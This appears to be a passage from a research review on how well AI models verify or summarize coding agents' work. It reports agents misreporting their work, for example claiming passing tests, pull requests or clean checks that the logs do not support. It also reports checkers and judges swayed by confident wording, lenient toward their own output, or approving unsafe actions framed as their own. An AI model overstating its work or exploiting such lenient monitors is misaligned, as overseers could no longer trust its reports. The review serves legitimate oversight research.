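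Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested the effect systematically. They replaced the names in a program with either neutral placeholders such as `var0` or names from an unrelated program. A model then had to choose between the correct description and that of the program that had supplied the misleading names, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

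| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could match code to its description without informative names. Misleading names led them to the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. When the models wrote summaries, the text also shifted towards the meaning of the misleading names, though it stayed closer to the correct description. Special prompts and further training did not remove the effect.

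Misleading names made no consistent difference in one test, where Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable and nearby code was enough to work it out. Names seem to matter most where a model has to judge what the code is for. These models are older, and current ones may do better.

The models' errors in this experiment followed the names, but a random program had generated those names, so the errors did not systematically favour anyone. In an agent's diff, names usually describe what the code is supposed to do, so relying on them would produce mostly errors in the agent's favour. Neither team tested this on diffs written by agents, but it is the most plausible way for an outside model to repeat an agent's overstatement.

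*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found that models summarized code less well after its names were replaced. On whole classes (bundles of related functions), scores out of 100 fell from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when its names were intact, but after they were replaced, it described line by line how numbers in a grid increased. Scores changed by less than six points on solutions to programming contests, where names are already short and uninformative.

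A summary with a lower score here can still be accurate. The judge, also GPT-4o, gave marks for capturing the program's intent, so an accurate line-by-line account of a grid could lose marks for not mentioning Minesweeper. The line-by-line account may still be safer for someone checking an agent's work.

Comments can mislead as names do, but they are easier to remove. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who hide false claims in a tool's code. The system deletes all comments, uses a second model to strip promotional or slanted words from names, and then has a model describe what the tool does. Someone using summaries of change records could ask for two versions, one from the original diff and one from a stripped copy, and check the code wherever they disagree. For the random-number function, the two versions would have disagreed in most cases, so the reader would have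 known to check the range.

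## How well models check agents' claims against logs

A second model can summarize a change record without seeing the agent's report, or it can check the report against the record. A checker that accepts a false claim in effect repeats the agent's error, and tests of checkers measure how often this happens. These tests do not give error rates for summaries, because a checker has seen the agent's claims and a summarizer may not have.

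### A lenient checker

In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of SWE-chat sessions, a language model judged most of the claims that software could not match to the log, about half of the total. It received each claim with a list of candidate actions from the session. To validate the model, the researchers sampled 99 verdicts, and a person who could not see the verdicts decided whether any action in the log supported each claim.

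| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 0.56. Given how often each of them said "supported", they would have agreed on about 45 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

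κ = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.185

The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person judged unsupported (59 per cent) and rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones (19 per cent). It therefore erred in the agent's favour more often than against it, even after allowing for the large number of unsupported claims in the sample.

The model's approval was weak evidence that a claim was supported. Of all 99 claims, 64 per cent were unsupported, and of those the model accepted, 56 per cent were unsupported. Its rejections were more useful, since the person agreed with 26 of the 33.

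One of the unsupported claims was "Created PR #117." The log contained eleven commands that inspected an automated test run, followed by reads of some configuration files, but no command that creates a pull request. A log can therefore record many related actions without the claimed one. The paper does not report how the model judged this claim.

The 59 per cent figure depends on the sample's two-to-one split between acceptances and rejections, which may not match the model's overall split because the researchers stratified the sample by the model's own verdicts. If the model had accepted half of the claims it ruled on, with acceptances and rejections each right as often as in the sample, it would have accepted 42 per cent of the unsupported claims and rejected 33 per cent of the supported ones, a much weaker bias. If it had accepted 80 per cent of claims, the figures would be 74 and 11 per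 cent. The study's overall rate of unsupported verdicts was 35.3 per cent, close to the third in the sample, so 59 per cent is probably not far off.

The sample was also difficult because the software had already dealt with the claims that were easiest to match. In an earlier round of coding that allowed "partial" as an answer, 77 per cent of the judgements were "partial". Without that option, the person may have changed most of these to "unsupported" and the model to "supported". If so, they disagreed about how much support a claim needs, not about what the log contained.

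The checker was probably a small model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims and to reconstruct the log from the report, but they do not state which model gave the verdicts. If it was Haiku, it was mostly judging work by its own model family, because 82.9 per cent of the sessions came from Claude Code. Models may rate their own output more highly. The researchers drew no conclusions from the verdicts.

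### A stronger checker with a list of likely errors

Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, which they tested on their labelled SWE-chat reports. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the whole report, along with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the team's classification of reporting errors, so it looks for specific problems, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the program.

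For comparison, the team gave the same model the same reports and records and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could search the records but had no list of error types and no required format.

The researchers ran both versions on 419 reports and scored them on 2,356 claims from 409 of these, excluding failed runs and claims with unresolved labels. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding unfaithful claims and for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 93.06 per cent and the plain request 80.42, a difference of 12.64 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49).

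The published percentages imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful and 1,872 faithful. The table sets the results beside those of the checker in the 99-claim sample, which appears as "small sample":

| | Small sample | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or unfaithful claims | 63 | 484 | 484 |
| Missed by the checker | 37 (59%) | 195 (40%) | 63 (13%) |
| Supported or faithful claims | 36 | 1,872 | 1,872 |
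| Wrongly rejected | 7 (19%) | 78 (4%) | 42 (2%) |
| Kappa | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

FaithDetector missed fewer false claims and raised fewer false alarms, so its instructions made the model more accurate, not just more suspicious. But it was still about six times as likely to miss an unfaithful claim as to reject a faithful one.

In one session, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this, while the plain request turned up no clear unfaithful claims in that part of the report.

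FaithDetector could also be too strict. Another agent reported that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. The file was absent from the directory before the command ran there, and the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed afterward that the file existed.

Yang and colleagues do not break down the 63 missed claims by type, so it is unclear how well FaithDetector handles the hardest type, in which the agent did make the edit but the edit does not have the effect the agent claimed.

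### How often the agent and the checker are both wrong

These counts also yield a value for *r*, the correlation between two writers' errors, which the field studies could not supply. Here the agent is wrong if its claim is unfaithful, and the checker is wrong if it misjudges the claim. For FaithDetector, *a* is 484 ÷ 2,356, or 0.205, and *s* is 105 ÷ 2,356, or 0.045. Both were wrong on 63 claims, or 0.027 of the total. Solving the earlier formula for *r* gives:

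r = (0.0267 − 0.2054 × 0.0446) ÷ sqrt(0.2054 × 0.7946 × 0.0446 × 0.9554) ≈ 0.21

The same calculation gives 0.46 for the plain request and 0.38 for the 99-claim sample. The plain request's value is close to the *r* of 0.5 in the earlier illustration. In both cases, the second reader missed 40 per cent of the agent's errors.

A positive *r* means only that the checker was wrong more often about unfaithful claims than about faithful ones. Misconceptions shared with the agent could cause this, but so could a general tendency to label claims as faithful. These values also cannot substitute for the *r* of a summarizer that never sees the agent's claims.

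### Why the two studies differ

The plain request did far better than the checker in the 99-claim sample, even though it had no list of error types. The list therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the studies.

Model strength probably explains a good part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model from 2026, while Haiku 4.5, if that was the checker, is a small model from 2025. But the two models checked different claims, and other conditions also differed.

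The checkers had different access to the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's checker received a list of candidate actions, while GPT-6 Astra could search the earlier conversation and the tool records. To check a claim that "all tests pass", a model needs the output of the test command as well as evidence that the agent ran it.

Even a full record contains only what the agent's commands printed. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered the output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this line alongside error messages. To catch the false claim, a checker would have had to notice the filter or know that the line does not rule out errors.

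The 99 claims were those that software could not match, and the person checking them had to answer yes or no even when the evidence was partial. Yang and colleagues' test was easier because they scored claims of every kind and excluded the ones they could not resolve. GPT-6 Astra might do considerably worse on the 99 claims, and running it on them would show whether it does.

In the second study, the 13-point gain came from FaithDetector's whole procedure, not just its list of error types. FaithDetector checks the report claim by claim, while a model asked to find "any" unfaithful claims, with no definition of "unfaithful", might stop after the most obvious ones. Yang and colleagues say that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the list. They also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. The same team wrote the list and the labels, so FaithDetector's instructions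 may have helped it match the annotators' standard as well as find mistakes.

### Commit messages altered to be wrong

*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests checkers on a much larger set, which includes commit messages altered so that they no longer match their diffs. The researchers started with 50,000 commits from Apache software projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the messages according to seven rules. These included changing the operation (for example from "add" to "remove"), naming the wrong file, leaving out a significant change, and giving a false purpose. After screening, the set contained 19,967 mismatched messages and 32,160 original ones. The researchers checked 700 of the altered messages by hand and confirmed that 694 were inconsistent with the code.

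Six open models then judged whether each message matched its diff. According to the paper's abstract, they recognised mismatched messages more reliably than matching ones, but its detailed results show the opposite. For DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, averaging the detection rates for the seven kinds of mismatch, weighted by their frequency, gives 73.05 per cent. The paper lists this figure as the model's success on *matching* messages. With the labels corrected, the results are:

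| Model | Mismatched messages accepted | Matching messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 18.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 40.2% | 15.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14.9% | 17.3% |

Five of the six models were lenient towards the message, and on average they accepted 36 per cent of the mismatches. The sixth, Kimi K2, was slightly harsh. All six missed the same 1,272 mismatches, so polling more of them would not have exposed those errors.

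Changing the prompt mostly changed how readily the models rejected messages. When Llama was asked to reason step by step, the share of mismatched messages it accepted fell from 78 to 30 per cent, but the share of matching messages it rejected rose from 12 to 46 per cent. Kimi K2's results changed in the same way, but less. FaithDetector's instructions, by contrast, reduced both kinds of error.

When Zhang and colleagues included 20 lines of surrounding code with each edit, five of the six models accepted more messages that did not match the edit. They were also somewhat better at recognising messages that did match, so the extra code seems to have made them more likely to approve messages overall.

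False purposes were the hardest to detect. On average, the models detected 47 per cent of false purposes and 73 per cent of wrong file names. In one case, a change made to fix a bug removed a debugging line, and the altered message said that the removal would improve monitoring. The diff did show the removal, and gpt-oss-20B accepted the message under all four prompts.

That verdict was wrong by the benchmark's standard but reasonable given the evidence. The deleted line could make a function report a size of zero, so removing it might well have seemed to improve monitoring, and the diff didn't show the real reason for the deletion.

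The benchmark may be easier than real checking. During screening, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own message from each diff, and the researchers kept an altered message only if Claude's message agreed with the original and not with the altered one. This removed bad test cases, but it probably also removed mismatches that were too subtle for Claude to notice. The diffs were also short, averaging 36 lines. On the other hand, most of these models are small, and all are more than a year old.

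### Review comments

*HalluJudge* tested newer models on comments that an AI reviewer had written about code changes at Atlassian. Two researchers labelled 143 comments, with a third breaking ties, and found that 32 made at least one claim the diff did not support. In an illustrative example, a change makes a program fetch a user's details without waiting for the result, and the comment warns of an attack through database queries, although the diff contains no such query.

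With the best prompt, which asked the model to argue for and against the comment before deciding, Gemini 3 scored an F1 of 0.85 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.76. With a direct question, they scored 0.82 and 0.75, so the elaborate prompt helped only a little. But even the direct question included a definition of an unsupported comment and a scoring guide, which the plain request to GPT-6 Astra lacked. Much of FaithDetector's advantage may have come from a clear standard rather than elaborate reasoning.

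The scores do not show how many unsupported comments the models missed. The best prompt's reported recall of 0.85 is impossible for 32 comments, since finding 27 gives 0.84 and finding 28 gives 0.88. The figures are probably averages over supported and unsupported comments.

The paper also compared the models' verdicts with developers' reactions to 557 comments and concluded that the two were well aligned. Developers had given a thumbs-up to 66 per cent of the comments overall, and to a barely higher share, 67 to 72 per cent, of those the models judged to be supported. This is weak evidence either way, because a thumbs-up doesn't show that the developer checked the comment's facts.

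The leniency in these studies may be a tendency to accept whatever text is being checked rather than a bias towards agents. This tendency would favour an agent when a model checks the agent's own report, but could hurt the agent when the model checks another model's criticism of its change, because false review comments often allege faults.

### Confident closing messages

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined judges that decide whether an agent completed its task. It used simulated customer-service conversations where the agent might, for example, tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database held no refund. Advani used the state of the database as the main standard rather than human coding, although a person checked 200 of the labels that separated false claims of success from admitted failures.

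Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 295 conversations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 0.5, and no model scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full specification of what the agent should have done.

Advani attributes this to the way agents end their conversations. When an agent used phrases such as "successfully completed", judges rated task completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, whether or not the agent had completed the task.

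Confident wording cannot fully explain the judges' poor performance, though. In one condition, the judges did not see the agent's closing message, and in another, they saw only the user's requests and the tool output. No judge scored above 0.65 in either condition. Withholding the self-report may therefore not be enough if the summarizer struggles to tell from the tool output whether the task succeeded.

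The paper also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, but that result is weak evidence of how well models check claims. The test compared agents that failed but claimed success with agents that failed and admitted it. A perfect judge would have marked every task in both groups as incomplete and so scored about 0.5.

Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did better than the judges. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training data. It learned from labelled examples which text patterns go with false success, so it could flag conversations for a person to review. It did not check claims against the database and could not identify which statement was wrong.

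The judges in this study are much less capable than current models, and they had to assess whole tasks rather than single claims. GPT-6 Astra's results on the SWE-chat reports suggest that newer models are harder to mislead, but no study has tested this by varying only the wording of the report.

If developers train agents using a judge that favours confident wording, the agents could learn to use more of it. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. The effect depends on the judge. In another experiment they cite, fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons.

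### Checking a claim and summarizing without it

A checker can use an agent's claim to decide where to look. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to turn the text boxes on a web page into drop-down menus. It changed one form, built the program successfully and reported "All changes are in place." The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. Because the agent said "all", a checker has a reason to search for controls it missed. A summarizer that had not seen the claim might write "changes the form to use a drop-down menu; the build succeeds". That summary is accurate and does not claim that the work is finished, but a reader would not learn from it that some controls were left unchanged.

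In other cases, the claim may make the model's task harder. An agent repairing a plug-in tested whether it would start, using a stand-in for the program it had to connect to. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plug-in should start normally. The plug-in hung the next time the user tried it. A checker has to decide whether the test justified the agent's assurance. A summarizer could report that the plug-in started with the stand-in, without saying whether it would start with the real program. But it could also make the same inference as the agent, since the successful test is in the record.

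Checkers and summarizers also handle omissions differently. A checker such as FaithDetector evaluates only the claims in a report, so if the agent deleted a table and never mentioned it, the report could still get a perfect score. A summarizer may mention the deletion because it starts from the change record. Agents' reports leave out most of what the agents did, so even a perfect checker would leave the user with a very incomplete account.

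A model may pass on other agents' reports without checking them, as Smyth and colleagues noted of Claude Opus 5 and its subagents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A confident account from a second model is therefore poor evidence that it checked the first agent's claims.

None of the studies in this section compares an agent's own report with both a checker and a summarizer that has not seen the report, on the same sessions. Yang and colleagues' labels would make such a comparison fairly easy. A model could summarize the records behind the 409 reports without seeing the reports. For each of the 484 unfaithful claims, a person would then note whether the summary contradicts it, repeats it or does not mention the subject. Researchers could compare the share repeated with the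 13 per cent that FaithDetector missed. They would need to count the share not mentioned separately, because leaving out the subject neither confirms the agent's error nor warns the user about it.

The same records could also show whether a report's wording sways the checker. Yang and colleagues propose an evaluation that pairs one record with three reports: an overstated one, a faithful one and one with too much hedging. They intend it for scoring agents, but it would also work for checkers. Because the record would stay the same, the agent's wording would be the likely cause if a checker accepted an overstatement that the summarizer did not make on its own.

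## How models judge their own work inside and outside the original conversation

The cheapest way to get a second review of an agent's work is to run the same model again. Both runs have the same training, so any improvement must come from what the second run is given to read and how the conversation presents it. Researchers can measure the effect of presentation by keeping the work the same and changing only whether it appears as the model's own earlier output or as text from a user.

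### One patch in three conversations

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code patches and tool actions, such as forwarding an email, for correctness or risk. They presented the work in three ways:

- Baseline: the patch is in the user's message in a new conversation, usually with no sign of who wrote it.
- Previous turn: the patch is in a turn labelled as the model's own, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
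- Same turn: the user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model gives both in one response.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the work more favourably in the previous-turn or same-turn condition than in the baseline. The work is the same in each condition, so a preference for a certain style of code cannot explain the difference.

The researchers also varied which model wrote the patch. Sometimes a model rated its own patch, and sometimes it rated another model's patch placed in a turn labelled as its own. This separates the effect of the label from the effect of having written the patch.

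For the correctness test, models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that an older, weaker model had failed to fix, to make wrong patches likely.

They measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with the AUROC, here the probability that a passing patch has a higher rating than a failing one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, where the model rated the patch in a fresh context; 0.92 in the previous-turn condition, where the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn; and 0.89 in the same-turn condition, where the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so the added errors were mainly lenient.

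Those figures are for a model rating its own patches. When a model rated another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn conditions. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent only on other models' patches would therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own.

Khullar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which models produced these figures. According to their chart's caption, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 rated them, but according to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was always the rater. On both accounts, the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 comes from one model rating its own patches. But if the caption is right, the comparison between a model's own work and another model's work is weaker, because the rater changes too. The ratings for all pairs of models are better evidence for that comparison, and there the bias was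 concentrated where the same model wrote and rated the patch.

The baseline of 0.99 is also too high to be a guide to how well models judge code in general. A commenter on the team's post about *Self-Attribution Bias* pointed out that almost all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which would be odd if the ratings tracked quality closely.

The bias also affected judgements of safety. The researchers hid unsafe instructions in code comments that looked like notes from the project's maintainers, and kept the patches in which a model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated company mailbox, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak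 appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction.

### What triggers the bias

When the patch was in the user's message, telling a model who wrote it made little difference. Average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch. Moving a diff into a new conversation could therefore reduce the bias much more than removing the agent's name from it.

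Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases, longer reasoning weakened it. They suggest that long reasoning may make the patch look less like the model's own recent output.

The cause is still unknown. One reader of the team's post wondered how much of the effect comes from having the patch in the context twice, and how much from the steps that led up to it. The experiments also don't show whether the errors are motivated, because the researchers changed how the work was presented but not the reward or the instructions about what to favour. The bias might come from training that rewards claims of success, or from a habit of continuing a conversation consistently.

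An agent writes its closing message under the conditions that produced the most lenient ratings. Its edits are in its own earlier turns, and it is responding to a request, from the user or in its instructions, to report how the work went. A tool that asks the same agent to "summarize the changes" at the end of a session keeps those conditions. Developers have a reason to build it this way because a follow-up question can reuse computation stored for the conversation and so costs less, as Khullar and colleagues note.

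A summarizer that receives the change record in a fresh context avoids most of this bias, even if it is the same model that made the changes, so starting a new conversation matters more for this bias than switching models. A chart of the baseline ratings in the comments on the team's post shows little systematic leniency by models towards their own patches.

The experiments are limited as evidence about summaries because each rating concerned a single patch or action, and the answer was a number or a decision to approve. In a long session, the agent may have defended its approach several times, or the software may have replaced its earlier turns with a handoff summary. Either could change the size of the bias, but Khullar and colleagues didn't test these conditions. They also didn't ask models to describe in prose what a patch does. A model that rates a broken patch too highly might still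 describe the patch's edits accurately.

### What a fresh context cannot supply

A test with written findings gave a less encouraging result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, took 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 takes account of both missed errors and false alarms:

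| What the reviewer had | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, the work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session, the work and the original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a first review there (p = 0.26). The model missed more than 70 per cent of the errors in every condition.

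The result of the comparison with a first review depends on whether one disputed run is included. Song excluded this run of first reviews after discovering that 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so they might not have been genuine model output. With the run included, the fresh session would have had a significant advantage. The remaining records are also unverified, and the paper has only one author and has not been peer reviewed.

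Even if the numbers are right, they do not contradict Khullar and colleagues. Song had inserted the errors into finished work, so the model was not judging its own mistakes. The task was also harder, because the model had to locate and describe each error instead of rating the whole piece. That is closer to what a summarizer does, and it suggests that when a model has to find a specific fault, removing the original conversation may matter less than how hard the fault is to find.

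Song also cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when a user supplied them. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5 per cent. In such cases the model has the knowledge it needs but cannot use it because of the conversation, so a fresh context should help.

A fresh context will not help if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a description of a function and a candidate implementation, without the conversation that had produced it. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, still judged half of the wrong implementations correct. Newer models would do better, but a fresh run of the same model would still have the same misconceptions,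 such as the one about `rstrip(".txt")`.

A different model might catch more errors, but only if it is capable enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) repeated the test with reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. A fresh Claude session paired with a GPT-5.4 review found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7 per cent. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

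The tests leave open whether a summarizer should also see the user's request. In the first test, reviewers that saw the request scored lower, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). In the second, withholding the request raised the scores of the two Gemini models by two or three points and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. A reviewer can often find planted errors without the request, but a summarizer needs it to notice that part of the task is missing.

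### Preference for a model's own output

When a model judges its own work in a fresh context, the conversation no longer shows that the model wrote it, but the work still has the model's style. Researchers studying self-preference examine whether models favour their own output because of that style.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) began this work with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They defined self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by people or other models, and self-recognition as its ability to tell its own outputs from those texts. Neither term implies that the model has any notion of itself, and a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

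Their tests used news summaries. In a post about the results, they report that all three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when compared with human ones. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), reviewing the literature in *Style, Not Self*, report that GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5 per cent of the time without special training. Training that improved self-recognition also increased self-preference.

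A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, not because the model is biased, so later studies compared the model's choice with an outside standard. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues subtracted independent "gold" judgements from the scores that models gave their own answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues used human scores as the reference. They found significant self-preference in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for some qualities and datasets but not others. They also found a preference for models of the same family.

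In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues studied models' preference for their own answers using tasks with verifiable answers. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified because their answers were better. But when a strong model answered wrongly, it was more likely than a weak one to favour its own answer.

That last result has another possible explanation. A model that could not solve a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, and keeping the question and the better rival answer the same. They then calculated:

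excess preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

On a set of programming problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own failing programs a 25.8 per cent chance of being the better answer, 10.3 points more than the 15.5 per cent or so it gave other models' failing programs. Most of what looked like self-preference was therefore a general difficulty in telling good programs from bad ones.

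In repeats of four earlier studies, this control removed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. On the programming problems, seven of the 11 models still showed statistically significant self-preference, ranging from 1 to 10 points. Asking judges to reason first had inconsistent effects, although Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that it reduced harmful self-preference.

For the news summaries, the excess was negative. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries about 20 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This casts doubt on the original finding, but the labels may be biased. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as the two judges, to decide which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favoured the judges' summaries, it would have labelled only their worst ones inferior, which would lower the excess.

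### Preference for related models

A summarizer is often a different model from the same family as the agent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models favor answers from their own family, using open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges from every family compared chat answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements, and no judge assessed its own answers.

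The obvious measure is how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others, but this confuses bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen's judge had a bias of 16 points and Yi's had none. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers:

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
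| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Qwen's and Yi's judges were equally biased toward their own models' answers, by 7.6 points. Qwen's answers were popular with every judge, which made its own judge look more biased than it was, while Yi's were unpopular, which hid its judge's bias. The bias ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce it.

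Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. The researchers calculated how probable each answer's words were according to the judging model. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token as other text. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect in their statistical model by 61 per cent, though this does not prove that predictability caused the preference. The judges also changed their verdict in 55.4 per cent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

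### Could this affect a summary of code?

The most relevant evidence on code comes from Barkhordar and Thapa. They had models choose the better of two short Python programs without telling them who had written each one. A third model judged the same pairs for comparison. Only one of the four model pairings showed a clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek chose Claude's 64 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model, chose Claude's 63 per cent of the time.

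The difference was about as large when both programs passed the tests or both failed, so correctness did not explain it. Much of it came from Claude's preference for documented code. When only one program had a docstring (a written description at the top of a function), Claude usually chose that program, even when judging programs by two other models. After the researchers removed docstrings, comments and type labels and replaced the local names, Claude no longer preferred its own code.

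Barkhordar and Thapa also found that models could barely recognise their own code. When shown one program at a time, they scored 49 to 58 per cent, where guessing would give 50. GPT-5 never labelled a program as its own in 1,668 attempts. When shown two programs, most models tended to pick the longer, better-documented one as their own. The programs averaged 7 to 20 lines, and most of the models were small or fast versions, so a frontier model reading a large diff might recognise its own work more often.

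A summarizer describes one diff rather than choosing between rivals, so a preference could affect it only by making that description too favorable. For instance, it might find the newsletter change easy to follow because a related model wrote it, and state that unsubscribed customers no longer get mail without checking whether the nightly job calls the edited function. None of these studies tested this. The nearest evidence is the baseline ratings from Khullar and colleagues, which suggest that the effect would be small, since models in a fresh context showed little leniency towards their own patches.

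If such a preference did affect summaries, switching to another developer's model might not remove it. Claude Haiku also preferred documented code when other models had written it, and an agent that writes confident docstrings could gain from them whichever model reads the diff. Stripping comments and docstrings from the diff would address this more directly.

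## How often different models make the same mistakes

A summarizer from another developer will correct an agent's mistake only if it does not make the same mistake itself. Most of the evidence on how often models make the same mistakes comes from exam questions, because hundreds of models have answered the same ones. In a few newer experiments, models reviewed code or voted on answers. None of them tested summaries of change records, so any conclusion about summaries is an inference.

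### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards. One, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, supplied the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's Helm, supplied the answers of 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions with four options.

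For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Wrong answers from two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, matched 97 per cent of the time. Meta built the vision model on a related text-only model, which fits this result. An agent and a summarizer with the same base model might share wrong answers this often, though this is only one pair. Wrong answers from Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, matched 99.87 per cent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

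### How much a different developer helps

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6. The estimates for an average pair are:

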